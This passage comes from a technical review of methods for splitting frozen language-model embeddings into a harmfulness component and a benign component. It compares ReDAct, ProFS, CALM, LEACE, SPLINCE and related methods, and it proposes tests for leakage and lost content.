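where $v$ is the prompt's goal component, $v^+$ that of its partner and $v_j^-$ those of prompts with other goals. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the loss vanishes only if the partner is more similar to the prompt than every non-match. Now suppose that two prompts with different goals had the same vector. Each would sooner or later appear among the other's non-matches, with the highest similarity that vectors of length one can have. No partner could beat it, so the loss would not vanish. Different goals must therefore have different vectors.

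This argument rules out too little information in a component, but not too much. A counterexample shows how far the gap goes. Give every goal its own vector $a$ of length one, at right angles to those of all other goals, and give every framing a vector $c$ in the same way. Then let

$$v_g = (\sqrt{0.8}\,a,\ \sqrt{0.2}\,c,\ 0,\ 0), \qquad v_f = (0,\ 0,\ \sqrt{0.2}\,a,\ \sqrt{0.8}\,c).$$

Two prompts with the same goal and different framings have goal components with an inner product of 0.8, while for two prompts with different goals it is at most 0.2. The same-goal pair therefore always has the higher inner product, so the goal loss approaches zero as the temperature does. By symmetry, so does the framing loss. The inner product of $v_g$ and $v_f$ is zero, and reconstruction can be perfect because the paper assumes that goal and framing together determine the prompt. Every term that the proposition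 covers reaches or approaches its minimum, yet both the goal and the framing can be fully recovered from either component.

At the temperature used in training, the goal loss somewhat discourages this outcome. With seven non-matches that all share the prompt's framing, the loss is 0.017 for the leaky component and 0.0003 for one that records only the goal. This difference is small compared with the other terms, and it vanishes in the limit that the proof requires. The adversarial classifier is the only part of ReDAct that directly penalises $v_g$ when the framing can be read from it, and the proposition leaves the classifier out.

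The guarantee for a component's own factor also depends on conditions that training may not meet. The statement assumes a sufficiently expressive decoder but sets no condition on the heads, which must be flexible enough to bring all prompts with one goal closer together than any two with different goals. The layer must also contain the goal. The proof also requires batches large enough that any confusable goal appears among the non-matches. ReDAct trains on batches of eight pairs and adds up the gradients of eight batches before each update. This makes the updates steadier, but each InfoNCE loss normally still compares a pair only with others in its own batch, which leaves at most seven non-matches.

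In practice, some goal information leaks into the framing component. On Llama-3-8B, a prompt's goal explains 37% of the variance in the goal component and 18% in the framing component.

### Adapting the designs to harmfulness

ReDAct's training procedure would carry over to harmfulness, with equal-harm pairs replacing goal pairs and same-topic pairs replacing framing pairs. The small batches would then matter more, because harmfulness has only two values. About half of the other prompts in a balanced batch share a given prompt's label, so a batch of eight pairs leaves three or four non-matches. Larger batches can be practical because the model is frozen, so one can compute each prompt's embedding once and store it. At two bytes per number, the last-token vectors of all 6,269 GoalFrameBench prompts from one layer of Llama-3-8B would take up about 51 megabytes, small enough to compare every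 prompt with every other in a single step.

Most of the remaining design choices can come from the linear systems. A PISCO-style regression can initialize $W_h$ to account for the overlap between harm and topic, and setting $W_b = I - W_h$ makes the two components sum to $e$ from the first step. Training would then adjust the split with the invariance loss, and with a centred version of Huang and colleagues' penalty if the prompts are balanced across topics. Each piece has a precedent in work on images or languages, but the searches found neither a linear harmfulness split nor a test of this combination.

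## Splits computed without gradient training

Averages and matrix decompositions over the same prompts can give $W_h$ and $W_b$ for a linear split without training. These methods usually take seconds and have no batch size or loss weights to tune, so they are worth trying first.

Splits computed without gradient training differ mainly in how they handle the two directions in $W_h = r\,p^\top$. Harm moves the embedding along $r$, and $p$ measures how much harm there is. Several popular methods estimate only one direction and use it as both $r$ and $p$, which leaves only one of the two components clean.

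### Singular value decomposition of paired differences

The simplest method estimates $r$:

1. Take pairs of prompts on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless, and subtract the harmless embedding from the harmful one.
2. Stack the differences as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition.
3. Keep the first $k$ right singular vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$.
4. Set $h = VV^\top e$ and $b = e - VV^\top e$.

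Wang and colleagues found their linear toxic subspace this way in 2021, using embeddings from a frozen BERT, an early language model. They had no ready-made pairs, so they created them by masking words. They used a toxicity classifier to find the word whose removal lowered the predicted toxicity most, replaced it with a blank token, and repeated this until the prediction fell below 0.25. In "You're a complete idiot", for example, they masked "idiot". They then ran principal component analysis on the differences between the paired embeddings and kept seven directions.

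The removal reduced the number of toxic Wikipedia comments that a linear classifier flagged from 867 to 14 out of 1,000. With a subspace fitted on Wikipedia comments, the classifier still flagged only 3 of 1,000 toxic comments from news sites, but a subspace fitted on web text left 170 toxic predictions on Wikipedia. In these cross-dataset tests, the average cosine between an embedding before and after removal ranged from 0.68 to 0.81, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the meaning survived. But masking the toxic words left average cosines of 0.94 to 0.97, so the projection changed the embeddings far more than masking did.

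The fall in toxic predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier was fitted before the removal and never refitted. Its false alarms on harmless Wikipedia comments fell too, from 134 to 6, so it was classifying nearly everything as harmless. When Wang and colleagues deleted only the fifth direction, toxic predictions rose from 1,001 to 1,978. The average cosine was still 0.983, so a tiny change had pushed almost every comment over the classifier's threshold. Deleting a direction sets that coordinate to zero, which may not be a neutral value. Subtracting the average embedding before the deletion and adding it back afterwards avoids the shift.

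Masking works better for insults than for harmful requests. No single word makes the spyware question harmful. A masked prompt also contains a blank that ordinary prompts lack, and the first singular vector could capture that difference, so rewritten pairs are safer.

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, give a reason for subtracting at all. Their method, ProFS, assumes that the embeddings of a toxic sentence and its non-toxic partner are

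$$x_i^+ = a_i^+\mu + Bf_i + \tilde B\tilde f_i + \varepsilon_i^+, \qquad x_i^- = a_i^-\mu + \tilde B\tilde f_i + \varepsilon_i^-.$$

Here $\mu$ is a direction common to all text, the columns of $B$ span the toxic subspace, $\tilde B\tilde f_i$ is the context that the two sentences share, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Subtraction cancels the context. What remains is the toxic part, some noise and a multiple of $\mu$, which ProFS removes before the decomposition:

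$$T = (X^+ - X^-)\left(I - \frac{\mu\mu^\top}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\right),$$

with the embeddings as the rows of $X^+$ and $X^-$, and $\mu$ estimated as the average non-toxic embedding. Without noise, the top singular vectors of $T$ span exactly the toxic subspace, apart from any part of it that lies along $\mu$. With noise, the error is at most a constant times the size of the noise divided by the strength of the weakest toxic direction, so faint kinds of toxicity are the hardest to recover.

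The step that removes $\mu$ is essential. On GPT-2, ProFS cut the toxicity score of the model's output from 48.00 to 26.83. Without that step, the score fell to 9.91, but the model produced nonsense. Its perplexity (how badly it predicts ordinary text) was 94.89 instead of 32.50. The direction $\mu$ corresponds to commas and common words like "the", which a model needs.

ProFS needed only 500 pairs for this result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes the model on pairs of better and worse answers, used 2,000 pairs and reached 36.36. Swapped labels barely affect ProFS, because swapping the two sentences in a pair only reverses the sign of a row of $T$, which leaves $T^\top T$, and therefore the singular vectors, unchanged. This doesn't protect against pairs in which neither sentence is toxic. The sign invariance also means that the method finds an axis but doesn't identify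 which end is toxic.

The context does not cancel completely in practice. Uppaal and colleagues looked up the words closest to each singular vector and found swear words for the first two but politics and general topics for the third and fourth. They kept two directions for GPT-2 and ten for larger models, and warn that a poor choice can badly damage a model's abilities. ProFS projects some of the model's weights, but the same $I - VV^\top$ can be applied to a frozen embedding.

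In the four-prompt example, every same-topic difference is $u$, so the decomposition returns $u$. The benign component $(0,\ 0.8t)$ contains no harm, but the harm score still includes 0.6 of each unit of topic. This method is therefore better for removing harm than for detecting it.

### A projector from class averages

Subtracting averages instead of individual prompts reduces the noise. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, do this to remove people's identities from frozen image embeddings, so that a company can search for reused backgrounds or forged documents without running face recognition. Their projector takes one pass:

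1. Average the embeddings of each person's photographs to get $\mu_i$, which evens out pose and lighting.
2. Subtract the average of these averages, and stack the results as the columns of a matrix $M$.
3. Take the top $r$ left singular vectors $U_r$ of $M$.
4. Replace each embedding $e$ with $(I - U_rU_r^\top)e$, rescaled to length one.

If $r$ equals the rank of $M$, the projection gives every person in the fitting set the same average embedding, so any linear score has the same average for each of them. Rescaling makes these averages differ slightly, because it stretches different photographs by different amounts. For people outside the fitting set, equal averages aren't guaranteed, and the method relies on the empirical claim that identity lies in much the same subspace for everyone.

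George and colleagues report that linear probes fell to nearly chance on unseen people, and that the projector carried over to a second dataset with little loss. This is encouraging, but they also found that linear probes could recover very little identity information even before projection, at the strict false-match rates they used. Their example projector for CLIP removes 192 of 512 dimensions, so the identity subspace is not small. They acknowledge that removing a linear subspace cannot rule out leakage to nonlinear or generative attacks.

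For harmfulness, $M$ is better built with one column per topic, equal to the average harmful embedding minus the average harmless one for that topic. Treating each kind of harm as a class would be a mistake, because the average spyware question and the average poisoning question also differ in topic. With a single topic, $M$ is the difference of two means, and when there are many, its singular values show how far the harm direction varies between them.

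### Whitening changes what counts as a right angle

All the projections so far delete a subspace at right angles. Whether two directions are at right angles depends on how the space is scaled, and the scale of an embedding is largely an accident of training. Whitening replaces it with a scale taken from the data. If $\mu$ is now the average of all the embeddings and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, with eigenvectors $U$ and eigenvalues $\Lambda$, the whitened embedding is

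$$\tilde e = W(e - \mu), \qquad W = \Sigma^{-1/2} = U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top.$$

Every direction then has a variance of one, and no two coordinates are correlated. The inner product of two directions $x$ and $y$ becomes $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}y$. For the four prompts,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}0.61 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}, \qquad u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v = 4(0.6) - 3(0.8) = 0.$$

The harm and topic directions have a cosine of 0.6 before whitening and are at right angles after it. Deleting $u$ in the whitened space and then undoing the whitening gives the correct oblique split.

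This works because harm and topic are uncorrelated among the four prompts. In the set of 200 prompts where 90% of the harmful ones were about security, the correlation between harm and topic is 0.8, and the cosine between the two directions after whitening is $-0.8$. Whitening replaces the overlap that comes from the model's geometry with whatever correlation the dataset has, so it helps only if the dataset is balanced.

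CALM, the method of Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025), in *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content*, whitens a language model's last-layer vectors before removing harmful directions. It starts from harmful answers to harmful prompts, harmless answers to the same prompts, and answers to everyday prompts. After whitening, it projects out the average everyday answer, as ProFS does with $\mu$, and finds the top $K$ singular vectors of the harmful answers and of the harmless ones separately. A rotation $Q$ lines these $2K$ directions up with the coordinate axes. A diagonal matrix $D$ sets the $K$ harmful axes to zero, and CALM then reverses the rotation and the whitening:

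$$e' = W^{-1}Q^{-1}DQW(e - \mu) + \mu.$$

The results comparing CALM with ProFS are mixed. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 20 directions, CALM raised the perplexity of harmful answers from 5.85 to 8.81, as intended, but also raised the perplexity of safe answers from 3.90 to 5.59. ProFS changed neither by more than 0.01. On Phi-3, the share of prompts for which the safe answer was less likely than the harmful one fell from 4.9% to 0.8% with the best setting of ProFS, and to 2.3% with the best setting of CALM. With five or more directions, CALM raised the perplexity of both safe and harmful answers above 150 on three Gemma models. Belo and colleagues credit whitening with the gains, but CALM also uses no paired differences and edits a different part of the model than ProFS does, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of whitening.

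The failures may come from estimation error, which whitening amplifies. Whitening divides by the square root of each eigenvalue, so it scales a direction with a variance of 0.0001 by 100. The covariance matrix for 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and Belo and colleagues estimated theirs from roughly 10,000 answers. They suggest that more data might help. Adding a small multiple of the identity to $\Sigma$ limits the amplification.

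A second problem is that the harmful and harmless directions probably overlap. In their test with five directions on the pretrained Llama-3-8B, the perplexity of safe answers was 72.3 without the rotation and 5.9 with it. If the harmful directions had already been at right angles to the harmless ones, rotating and rotating back would have made no difference. Overlap is likely when each set comes from whole answers instead of differences.

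### Erasing what a linear classifier can use

Concept erasure starts from labels instead of pairs. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, compare the main methods. The oldest of these, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict harm from the embeddings.
2. Delete the direction of its weight vector, at right angles.
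3. Repeat on the result until the classifier can no longer predict harm.

A good classifier's weights give the measuring direction $p$, not $r$. In the four-prompt example, deleting $p = (1, -0.75)$ leaves $b = (t + 0.6s)v$, whose coefficient still rises with harm. The second round must also delete $v$, which leaves nothing. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, so a second round doesn't empty them, but each extra round can still remove benign content.

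Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) removes harm in one step by using both directions. For a yes-or-no label, let $\delta$ be the average harmful embedding minus the average harmless one. With embeddings centred on their overall average,

$$W_b = I - \frac{\delta\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}, \qquad W_h = I - W_b.$$

LEACE sets $r = \delta$ and $p \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Least-squares regression of the label on the embedding, as in PISCO, gives the same direction as $p$. LEACE is equivalent to whitening the embedding, orthogonally projecting out the whitened $\delta$, and undoing the whitening. On the four prompts, it returns the correct split, and both components are clean.

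LEACE guarantees that $b$ has zero covariance with the label, so a linear classifier trained on $b$ with a standard loss, such as logistic loss, can do no better than one that ignores $b$. Holsteg and colleagues call this linear guardedness. Among all linear maps with this property, LEACE changes the embeddings least, measured by average squared distance. The guarantee is exact for the data used in fitting but only approximate for new prompts, especially if LEACE was fitted on fewer prompts than the embedding has dimensions.

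It also says less than it seems to if topic and harm are correlated. In the unbalanced set of 200 prompts, LEACE keeps a single number in $b$:

| Prompts | Count | Number left in $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, security | 90 | 0.2 |
| Harmful, cooking | 10 | −1.8 |
| Harmless, security | 10 | 1.8 |
| Harmless, cooking | 90 | −0.2 |

The average is zero for both harmful and harmless prompts, so the guarantee holds and logistic regression detects no difference between them. But labeling every prompt with a positive number as harmful is correct for 180 of the 200 prompts. The Python and spyware questions also have very different benign components, 1.8 and 0.2, even though they share a topic. This happens because $\delta$ here is $u + 1.6v$, which contains more topic than harm. With 50 prompts of each type, $\delta$ is $u$ and the problem disappears.

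SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version of the paper) extends LEACE by protecting a second property. Suppose $y$ records the topic. SPLINCE deletes the same direction as LEACE but requires the covariance between the embedding and $y$ to stay exactly as it was. With $\Sigma_{ez}$ and $\Sigma_{ey}$ for the embedding's covariance with the harm label $z$ and with the topic, the two conditions and the solution are

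$$W_b\Sigma_{ez} = 0, \qquad W_b\Sigma_{ey} = \Sigma_{ey}, \qquad W_b = W^{-1}V(U^\top V)^{-1}U^\top W.$$

In this formula, the columns of $U$ span the orthogonal complement of the whitened harm covariance, and the columns of $V$ span a subspace of the same dimension that contains the whitened topic covariance. If the two covariances are orthogonal after whitening, as with the balanced prompts, SPLINCE and LEACE coincide.

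SPLINCE can't recover information that LEACE lost. Holsteg and colleagues prove that if two projections delete the same subspace, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after either one. On the unbalanced prompts, SPLINCE keeps the same single number as LEACE, but to restore the covariance with topic, it makes the benign component about 3.6 times as long and slightly changes its direction. These changes matter only if whatever reads $b$ is frozen or regularised.

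A language model's own output layer is such a reader. Holsteg and colleagues removed stereotypes about professions from the last layer of Llama models while trying to keep factual gender cues, such as "waitress". They measured how much each kind of cue multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", where 1 means no effect. For Llama 2 7B, LEACE and SPLINCE reduced the stereotype effect from 3.59 to 0.85 and 0.79. The factual effect fell from 15.71 to 12.14 with LEACE but rose to 24.27 with SPLINCE. SAL, which removes the same subspace by orthogonal projection, without whitening, reduced the factual effect to 5.90. For Llama 3 8B, the factual effect fell with every method, from 19.02 to 13.43 with SPLINCE and 7.68 with LEACE. SPLINCE protected the factual cue best, but the model's behaviour still changed even though SPLINCE kept a covariance fixed. SPLINCE also sometimes fails in middle layers, where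 a harmfulness split would probably go.

### Comparing two kinds of difference

Erasure methods need balanced labels, while contrastive pairs can supply the balance themselves. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, compare how the embedding changes when a prompt is paraphrased and when its meaning changes. To apply their method to harmfulness, let $A$ be the average of $dd^\top$ over the differences $d$ within equal-harm pairs, and $B$ the same average over same-topic pairs. The method looks for directions $w$ that vary a lot when harm changes and little when it doesn't, by solving

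$$Bw = \lambda(A + \epsilon I)w.$$

The solutions are called generalized eigenvectors, and $\lambda$ is the ratio of the two kinds of variation. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero in directions where the equal-harm pairs never differ. Dasgupta and colleagues take the $k$ directions with the largest ratios, orthogonalize them, and project the embedding onto them to get one component, with the remainder as the other.

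Dasgupta and colleagues tested the components by swapping them between prompts in nine language models and measuring how far the next-token prediction moved. In Llama-3-8B, it moved by 0.04 when the meaning component came from a paraphrase, 0.36 when it came from a prompt with a changed meaning, and 0.99 when it came from an unrelated prompt. Swapping the remainder changed the output even between paraphrases, and the size of the change did not consistently depend on whether the meaning differed. They conclude that the remainder still contains some meaning.

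The four-prompt example suggests why. The top generalized eigenvector there is $p$ as $\epsilon$ approaches zero, so the harm score is exactly right. But deleting $p$ at right angles leaves $b = (t + 0.6s)v$, the same leak as after one round of INLP. The remedy is to keep the generalized eigenvectors, as the columns of $V$, for measuring, and to delete along the directions in which harm moves the embedding:

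$$W_h = BV(V^\top BV)^{-1}V^\top, \qquad W_b = I - W_h.$$

This gives the correct split in the example, but Dasgupta and colleagues did not test it. They fitted their directions separately around each of 1,400 prompts, so the claim that a single set works for all harmful requests would be stronger than theirs.

The same two matrices also solve one of the training problems from earlier. If $W_b = I - W_h$, the squared invariance loss is a quadratic function of $W_h$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

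$$W_hA = (I - W_h)B, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W_h = B(A + B)^{-1}.$$

Gradient descent on that loss could at best approach this answer. The solution also shows a weakness in the loss, which can leave part of the harm signal in $b$. With $\epsilon = 0$, a generalized eigenvector with ratio $\lambda$ has a fraction $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of its reading in $h$ and the rest in $b$. At $\lambda = 9$, a tenth of the harm signal stays in $b$, and a retrained probe can recover the full signal by multiplying by ten. The formula with $V$ rounds each fraction to one or zero, as removal requires.

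### When trained maps are worth the cost

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences (toxic subspace, ProFS) | Same-topic pairs | Finds the harm subspace if context cancels and there is no noise | Topic in $h$; how many directions to keep |
| Class-average projector | Several examples per class | Equal averages for the fitted classes, before rescaling | New classes; nonlinear leakage |
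| CALM | Three sets of answers, a stable covariance estimate | Nothing about what a probe can read | Overlapping directions; failure on some models |
| INLP | Harm labels | The last classifier it trained fails | How much benign content it removes |
| LEACE | Harm labels, covariance estimate | Zero covariance between $b$ and the label, with the least change | Correlated topics; nonlinear leakage |
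| SPLINCE | Harm and topic labels, covariance estimate | As LEACE, and unchanged covariance with topic | Larger distortion; middle layers |
| Generalized eigenvectors | Both kinds of pairs | The largest ratio of harm variation to other variation | Harm in $b$ after a right-angled projection |

LEACE on balanced prompts is a sensible starting point for a detector, and its harm score takes no more compute than a regression. The generalized eigenvector formula is suited to removal along several directions, since it uses both kinds of pairs and has only $k$ and $\epsilon$ to set.

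There is little evidence on whether gradient training produces better splits. Uppaal and colleagues compare ProFS with fine-tuning, and Holsteg and colleagues cite findings that LEACE and SAL beat RLACE, which trains its projection against a linear classifier. Neither comparison includes maps trained to split an embedding and reconstruct it.

Training is clearly useful when no formula gives the split. If $b$ has to rank prompts by topic in a search engine, the loss depends on cosines and is no longer quadratic. A small network may also be needed if harm can be detected only from a combination of facts that the frozen layer has not already combined. For linear maps with squared losses, training mostly adds computing time. ReDAct took about four hours per layer on an H100, whereas the largest step in LEACE, inverting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, takes seconds on an ordinary computer. To justify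 the extra time, a trained split should outperform a computed split of the same rank, fitted to the same pairs, on held-out topics.

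## Testing a split for leakage and lost content

A fair comparison between a trained split and a computed one requires running the same tests on both, with topics absent from the fitting data. Six checks cover most of what can go wrong. The first four need only stored embeddings, so they come before the two that require running the model again.

| Check | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predict harm and topic from each component | $h$ predicts harm and $b$ predicts topic about as well as $e$ does; the other two predictions are near chance | $b$ predicts harm among prompts on one topic, or $h$ predicts topic among equally harmful prompts |
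| 2. Train new probes after the removal | A new harm probe on $b$ stays near chance | The new probe succeeds, even if the old one fails |
| 3. Try nonlinear probes | A small network does no better than a linear probe | The network finds harm in $b$ |
| 4. Delete other subspaces of the same size | The harm probe barely changes | The harm probe suffers as much as it did from the split |
| 5. Rebuild $e$ and run the model on it | Small squared error and nearly the same output | Small squared error but different output |
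| 6. Swap one component between two prompts | Only the matching property of the output changes | Both properties change, or neither does |

### Predicting both properties from both components

Two properties and two components make four measurements. For ReDAct, Farzam and colleagues report them as eta squared ($\eta^2$), the share of a component's variance that a label explains. Sort the prompts into groups by label, and let group $g$ have $n_g$ prompts with average vector $\bar v_g$. If $\bar v$ is the average over all prompts, then for a vector

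$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g\lVert \bar v_g - \bar v\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert v_i - \bar v\rVert^2}.$$

The value is 0 if all groups have the same average and 1 if every prompt sits exactly at its group's average.

The orthogonal projection from the four-prompt example reconstructs the embedding perfectly, so only the table reveals its leakage. Its harm score, $h = s + 0.6t$, gets 0.25 of its variance from harm and 0.36 from topic. Harm therefore explains 41% of the variance in $h$ and topic 59%, so the "harmful" component is mostly about topic. The benign component looks perfect, with 100% for topic and 0% for harm.

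ReDAct's values for Llama-3-8B are:

| | Goal component | Framing component |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by goal | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Variance explained by framing | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Goal explains twice as much of the goal component as framing does, but framing explains only slightly more of the framing component than goal does. Farzam and colleagues regard this pattern as successful disentanglement with controlled leakage, which is a fair description of the goal component but overstates the separation in the framing component. The results for most of their other models are similar. For Mistral-7B, the paper gives two sets of values that disagree. In one, framing explains more of the framing component than goal does (0.23 against 0.19), and in the other, goal explains slightly more (0.26 against 0.25).

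These numbers are hard to interpret without a chance level. Even random labels explain some variance, because a small group's average differs from the overall average by chance. With $N$ prompts in $k$ groups, shuffled labels give an average $\eta^2$ of $(k-1)/(N-1)$. GoalFrameBench has 6,269 prompts, including 983 plain requests. If each plain request is a different goal and the table uses the whole dataset, the chance level for goal is $982/6268$, or about 0.16. Most of the 0.18 would then be noise, and little goal information would be leaking into the framing component. Framing has its own chance level, which depends on the number of framings, so the true gap between 0.22 and 0.18 could be wider or narrower. Shuffling the labels and recomputing $\eta^2$ would give both chance levels in minutes. A harm label has only two groups, so its chance level is negligible, but 100 topics among 1,000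 prompts would give 0.10.

Leakage can also be complete when $\eta^2$ is low, because $\eta^2$ measures the share of variance a property explains, not whether a classifier can recover the property. In the earlier counterexample to ReDAct's guarantee, where each component holds a faint copy of the other's factor, goal explains only about 20% of the framing component's variance, but a classifier could still identify the goal every time. Each cell of the table should therefore include a probe's accuracy next to its $\eta^2$.

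Accuracy also has to be compared with the right baseline. In the set of 200 prompts where 90% of the harmful ones are about security, a classifier can still predict harm from a perfectly clean $b$ with 90% accuracy, because $b$ contains the topic. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) reports this effect in classifiers trained against an adversary. The adversary's accuracy stopped falling at about the level set by the correlation between the two labels. Reaching this level doesn't prove that the removal worked, since a representation that still contains the unwanted property can give the same accuracy. Testing one topic at a time, with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, avoids this ambiguity because the target accuracy is then 50%.

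### Why an old probe can fail where a new one succeeds

After a removal, one can apply the old probe to the changed vectors (a frozen probe) or train a new probe on them (a retrained probe). The two can give opposite results.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on language, using four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They estimated language subspaces from 7,500 mathematics problems, each in eleven languages, using two methods. MEAN-SVD decomposes the average embedding of each language. DIFFPCA subtracts each problem's average over its translations and finds the main directions in what remains. They then deleted each subspace from the embeddings of 250 other problems and trained logistic regressions to identify the language. They kept all translations of a problem together in either the training or the test data, so no regression was tested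 on a problem it had been trained on.

The accuracies after deleting ten directions from one middle layer were:

| Model | Frozen, MEAN-SVD | Frozen, DIFFPCA | Retrained, either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 100.0% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 100.0% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 100.0% |

Retrained probes scored at least 99.7% at every layer, subspace size and removal strength tested, compared with about 9% for guessing. Some of those settings removed the subspace only partially, and partial removal is invertible, so the probes were expected to succeed there. But they did as well after complete removal, even of 100 directions.

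The frozen and retrained probes can give different results. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and harm raises the first from 0 to 10 and the second from 0 to 1. A probe trained on these vectors will rely mostly on the first number. For example, it might add the first number to a tenth of the second and label a prompt harmful if the total exceeds 5.05. Setting the first number to 0 leaves harmful prompts at (0, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 0). These score 0.1 and 0, so the frozen probe labels them all harmless. A probe retrained on the edited vectors relies on the second number and makes no mistakes.

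Shifted vectors, rather than lost information, cause part of the frozen probe's failure. If the deletion set the first number to its average of 5 instead of 0, the scores would be 5.1 and 5, and the old threshold would still separate them. Punglia and colleagues project without first subtracting the mean, so a similar shift may explain some of their low frozen accuracies.

Language may be unusually hard to remove because it affects every word of a prompt. The two subspaces also missed much of it. At the layer where MEAN-SVD captured least in each model, the ten directions from either method captured less than half of the squared difference between translations of the 250 test problems. Harm may occupy fewer directions, but it also survived the deletion of a single direction in the earlier experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and other instruction-tuned models. For a harmfulness split, a frozen probe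 is useful only for testing whether one existing detector will keep working on $b$.

### When a probe measures something else

Kumar and colleagues criticize retrained probes too, proving that a probe may use features other than the property it is meant to detect, even when that property alone would be enough for perfect accuracy. This happens when another feature helps classify the prompts closest to the decision boundary.

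For example, give each prompt one number for harm and one for topic:

| Prompt | Harm | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline harmful, security | 1 | 1 |
| Borderline harmless, cooking | −1 | −1 |
| Plainly harmful, cooking | 3 | −1 |
| Plainly harmless, security | −3 | 1 |

Harm and topic are uncorrelated as labels, and the first number separates harmful from harmless perfectly. A probe that uses only that number has a margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest prompt) of 1, while a probe that weights both numbers equally has a margin of 1.41. Logistic regression on separable data moves towards the widest margin as training continues, so it will end up using topic as much as harm.

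Deleting that probe's direction then removes only part of the information about harm and part of the information about topic, leaving a mixture of the two. The two borderline prompts both have a value of 0, while the plainly harmful cooking prompt is at 2.83 and the plainly harmless security prompt is at −2.83.

Kumar and colleagues checked this by applying iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to classifiers that did not use the unwanted property. A good removal method would not change such a classifier. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another and the unwanted property is the presence of words like "never", accuracy fell to chance at every nonzero level of correlation. A drop in performance after removal is therefore poor evidence that a model was using the removed property.

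This criticism applies most strongly to using a probe to choose what to delete. A leakage test only measures whether anything in $b$ predicts harm. Among prompts on the same topic, a probe's weight on topic adds the same amount to every score, so it can't raise the accuracy. High accuracy could still come from another difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as length, so the test pairs need to be chosen as carefully as the training pairs.

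For samples that mix topics, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score. It uses only the prompts that go against the correlation, which in the set of 200 are the ten harmful cooking prompts and the ten harmless security prompts:

$$\psi = \left|1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the probe on these prompts}}{\text{accuracy of a clean probe on these prompts}}\right|.$$

The clean probe is trained on a subset where the other label never varies, such as security prompts alone. If the probe on $h$ is right for 12 of the 20 prompts and the clean probe for 18, the score is $1 - 0.6/0.9 \approx 0.33$, which suggests that $h$ depends on topic. But with only 20 prompts, one more correct answer from the probe on $h$ would lower the score by about 0.06.

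The same idea can test whether $b$ has lost content. A topic classifier is trained only on harmless prompts, so that it doesn't learn to use harm as a cue, and then applied to $b$. Its accuracy should not drop, and its predictions should not start to differ between harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic. If the frozen classifier fails, retraining it on $b$ shows whether the topic information is gone or has only moved.

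### How strong a probe to use

A linear probe can miss information about harm that a small neural network easily finds. After LEACE on the unbalanced set of 200, sorting the examples by the number left in $b$, from lowest to highest, gives four groups labelled harmful, harmless, harmful and harmless. Logistic regression finds no information about the labels in this number, but a network with a few hidden units can place a boundary between each pair of neighbouring groups and classify all 200 examples correctly.

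The objection to nonlinear probes is that a powerful one might infer harm from other information. Whether the spyware question is harmful depends on what it asks, and $b$ is supposed to keep its topic and wording. If $b$ still encodes "flatmate", "antivirus" and "hidden", a large enough network with enough examples can learn that this combination indicates harm. No benign component that keeps all the wording could pass such a test, so the aim of keeping everything except harm is contradictory if "everything" includes the words that make a request harmful.

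A workable test uses a probe fixed in advance, such as a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. It holds out whole topics and varies the number of training prompts. If the network can detect harm from $b$ after 50 examples, the information is easily available, but if it needs 50,000, the network may be doing most of the computation itself. The same network should also be trained on $e$ and on shuffled labels. A score well above chance with shuffled labels means the test data have leaked into training.

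How strict the leakage test should be depends on what system will use $b$. A search engine that scores embeddings linearly can't use harmful information encoded nonlinearly in $b$, but the later layers of a language model might.

### Comparing with other subspaces of the same size

Deleting any large enough part of an embedding will lower a probe's accuracy, so a drop means little without a control. The usual control is to delete the same number of random directions. Punglia and colleagues found that this left their frozen language probes at 100% accuracy, which suggests that the language subspaces are specific.

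A few random directions are too easy a control to beat, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they contain very little of an embedding. In Qwen2.5, 100 random directions held only 2.8% of the squared difference between translations, while 100 DIFFPCA directions held 74%.

Punglia and colleagues therefore added a harder control: they deleted the ten directions in which the embeddings vary most, found without language labels. This cut the frozen probe's accuracy to 36.4% for Qwen2.5, 18.6% for Qwen3 and 29.1% for GLM-Z1. For Qwen3 and GLM-Z1, accuracy fell further than when either language subspace was deleted. The drop in a frozen probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that the language subspaces are specific to language.

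This control could be unfair for language, because language may be a major source of variation in a multilingual dataset. The high-variance directions would then be language directions. This is less of a concern for harm, because the main harm direction is nearly at right angles to the direction of greatest variation among benign prompts. Deleting high-variance directions should therefore remove topic and leave most of the harm.

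Random subspaces also provide a baseline for $h$. If a random projection of $e$ to 64 numbers predicts harm with 93% accuracy, then 95% accuracy from a 64-number $h$ is weak evidence that the split worked. The comparison should also test how well each predicts topic, which a random projection usually will and a good $h$ will not.

### Running the model on the rebuilt vector

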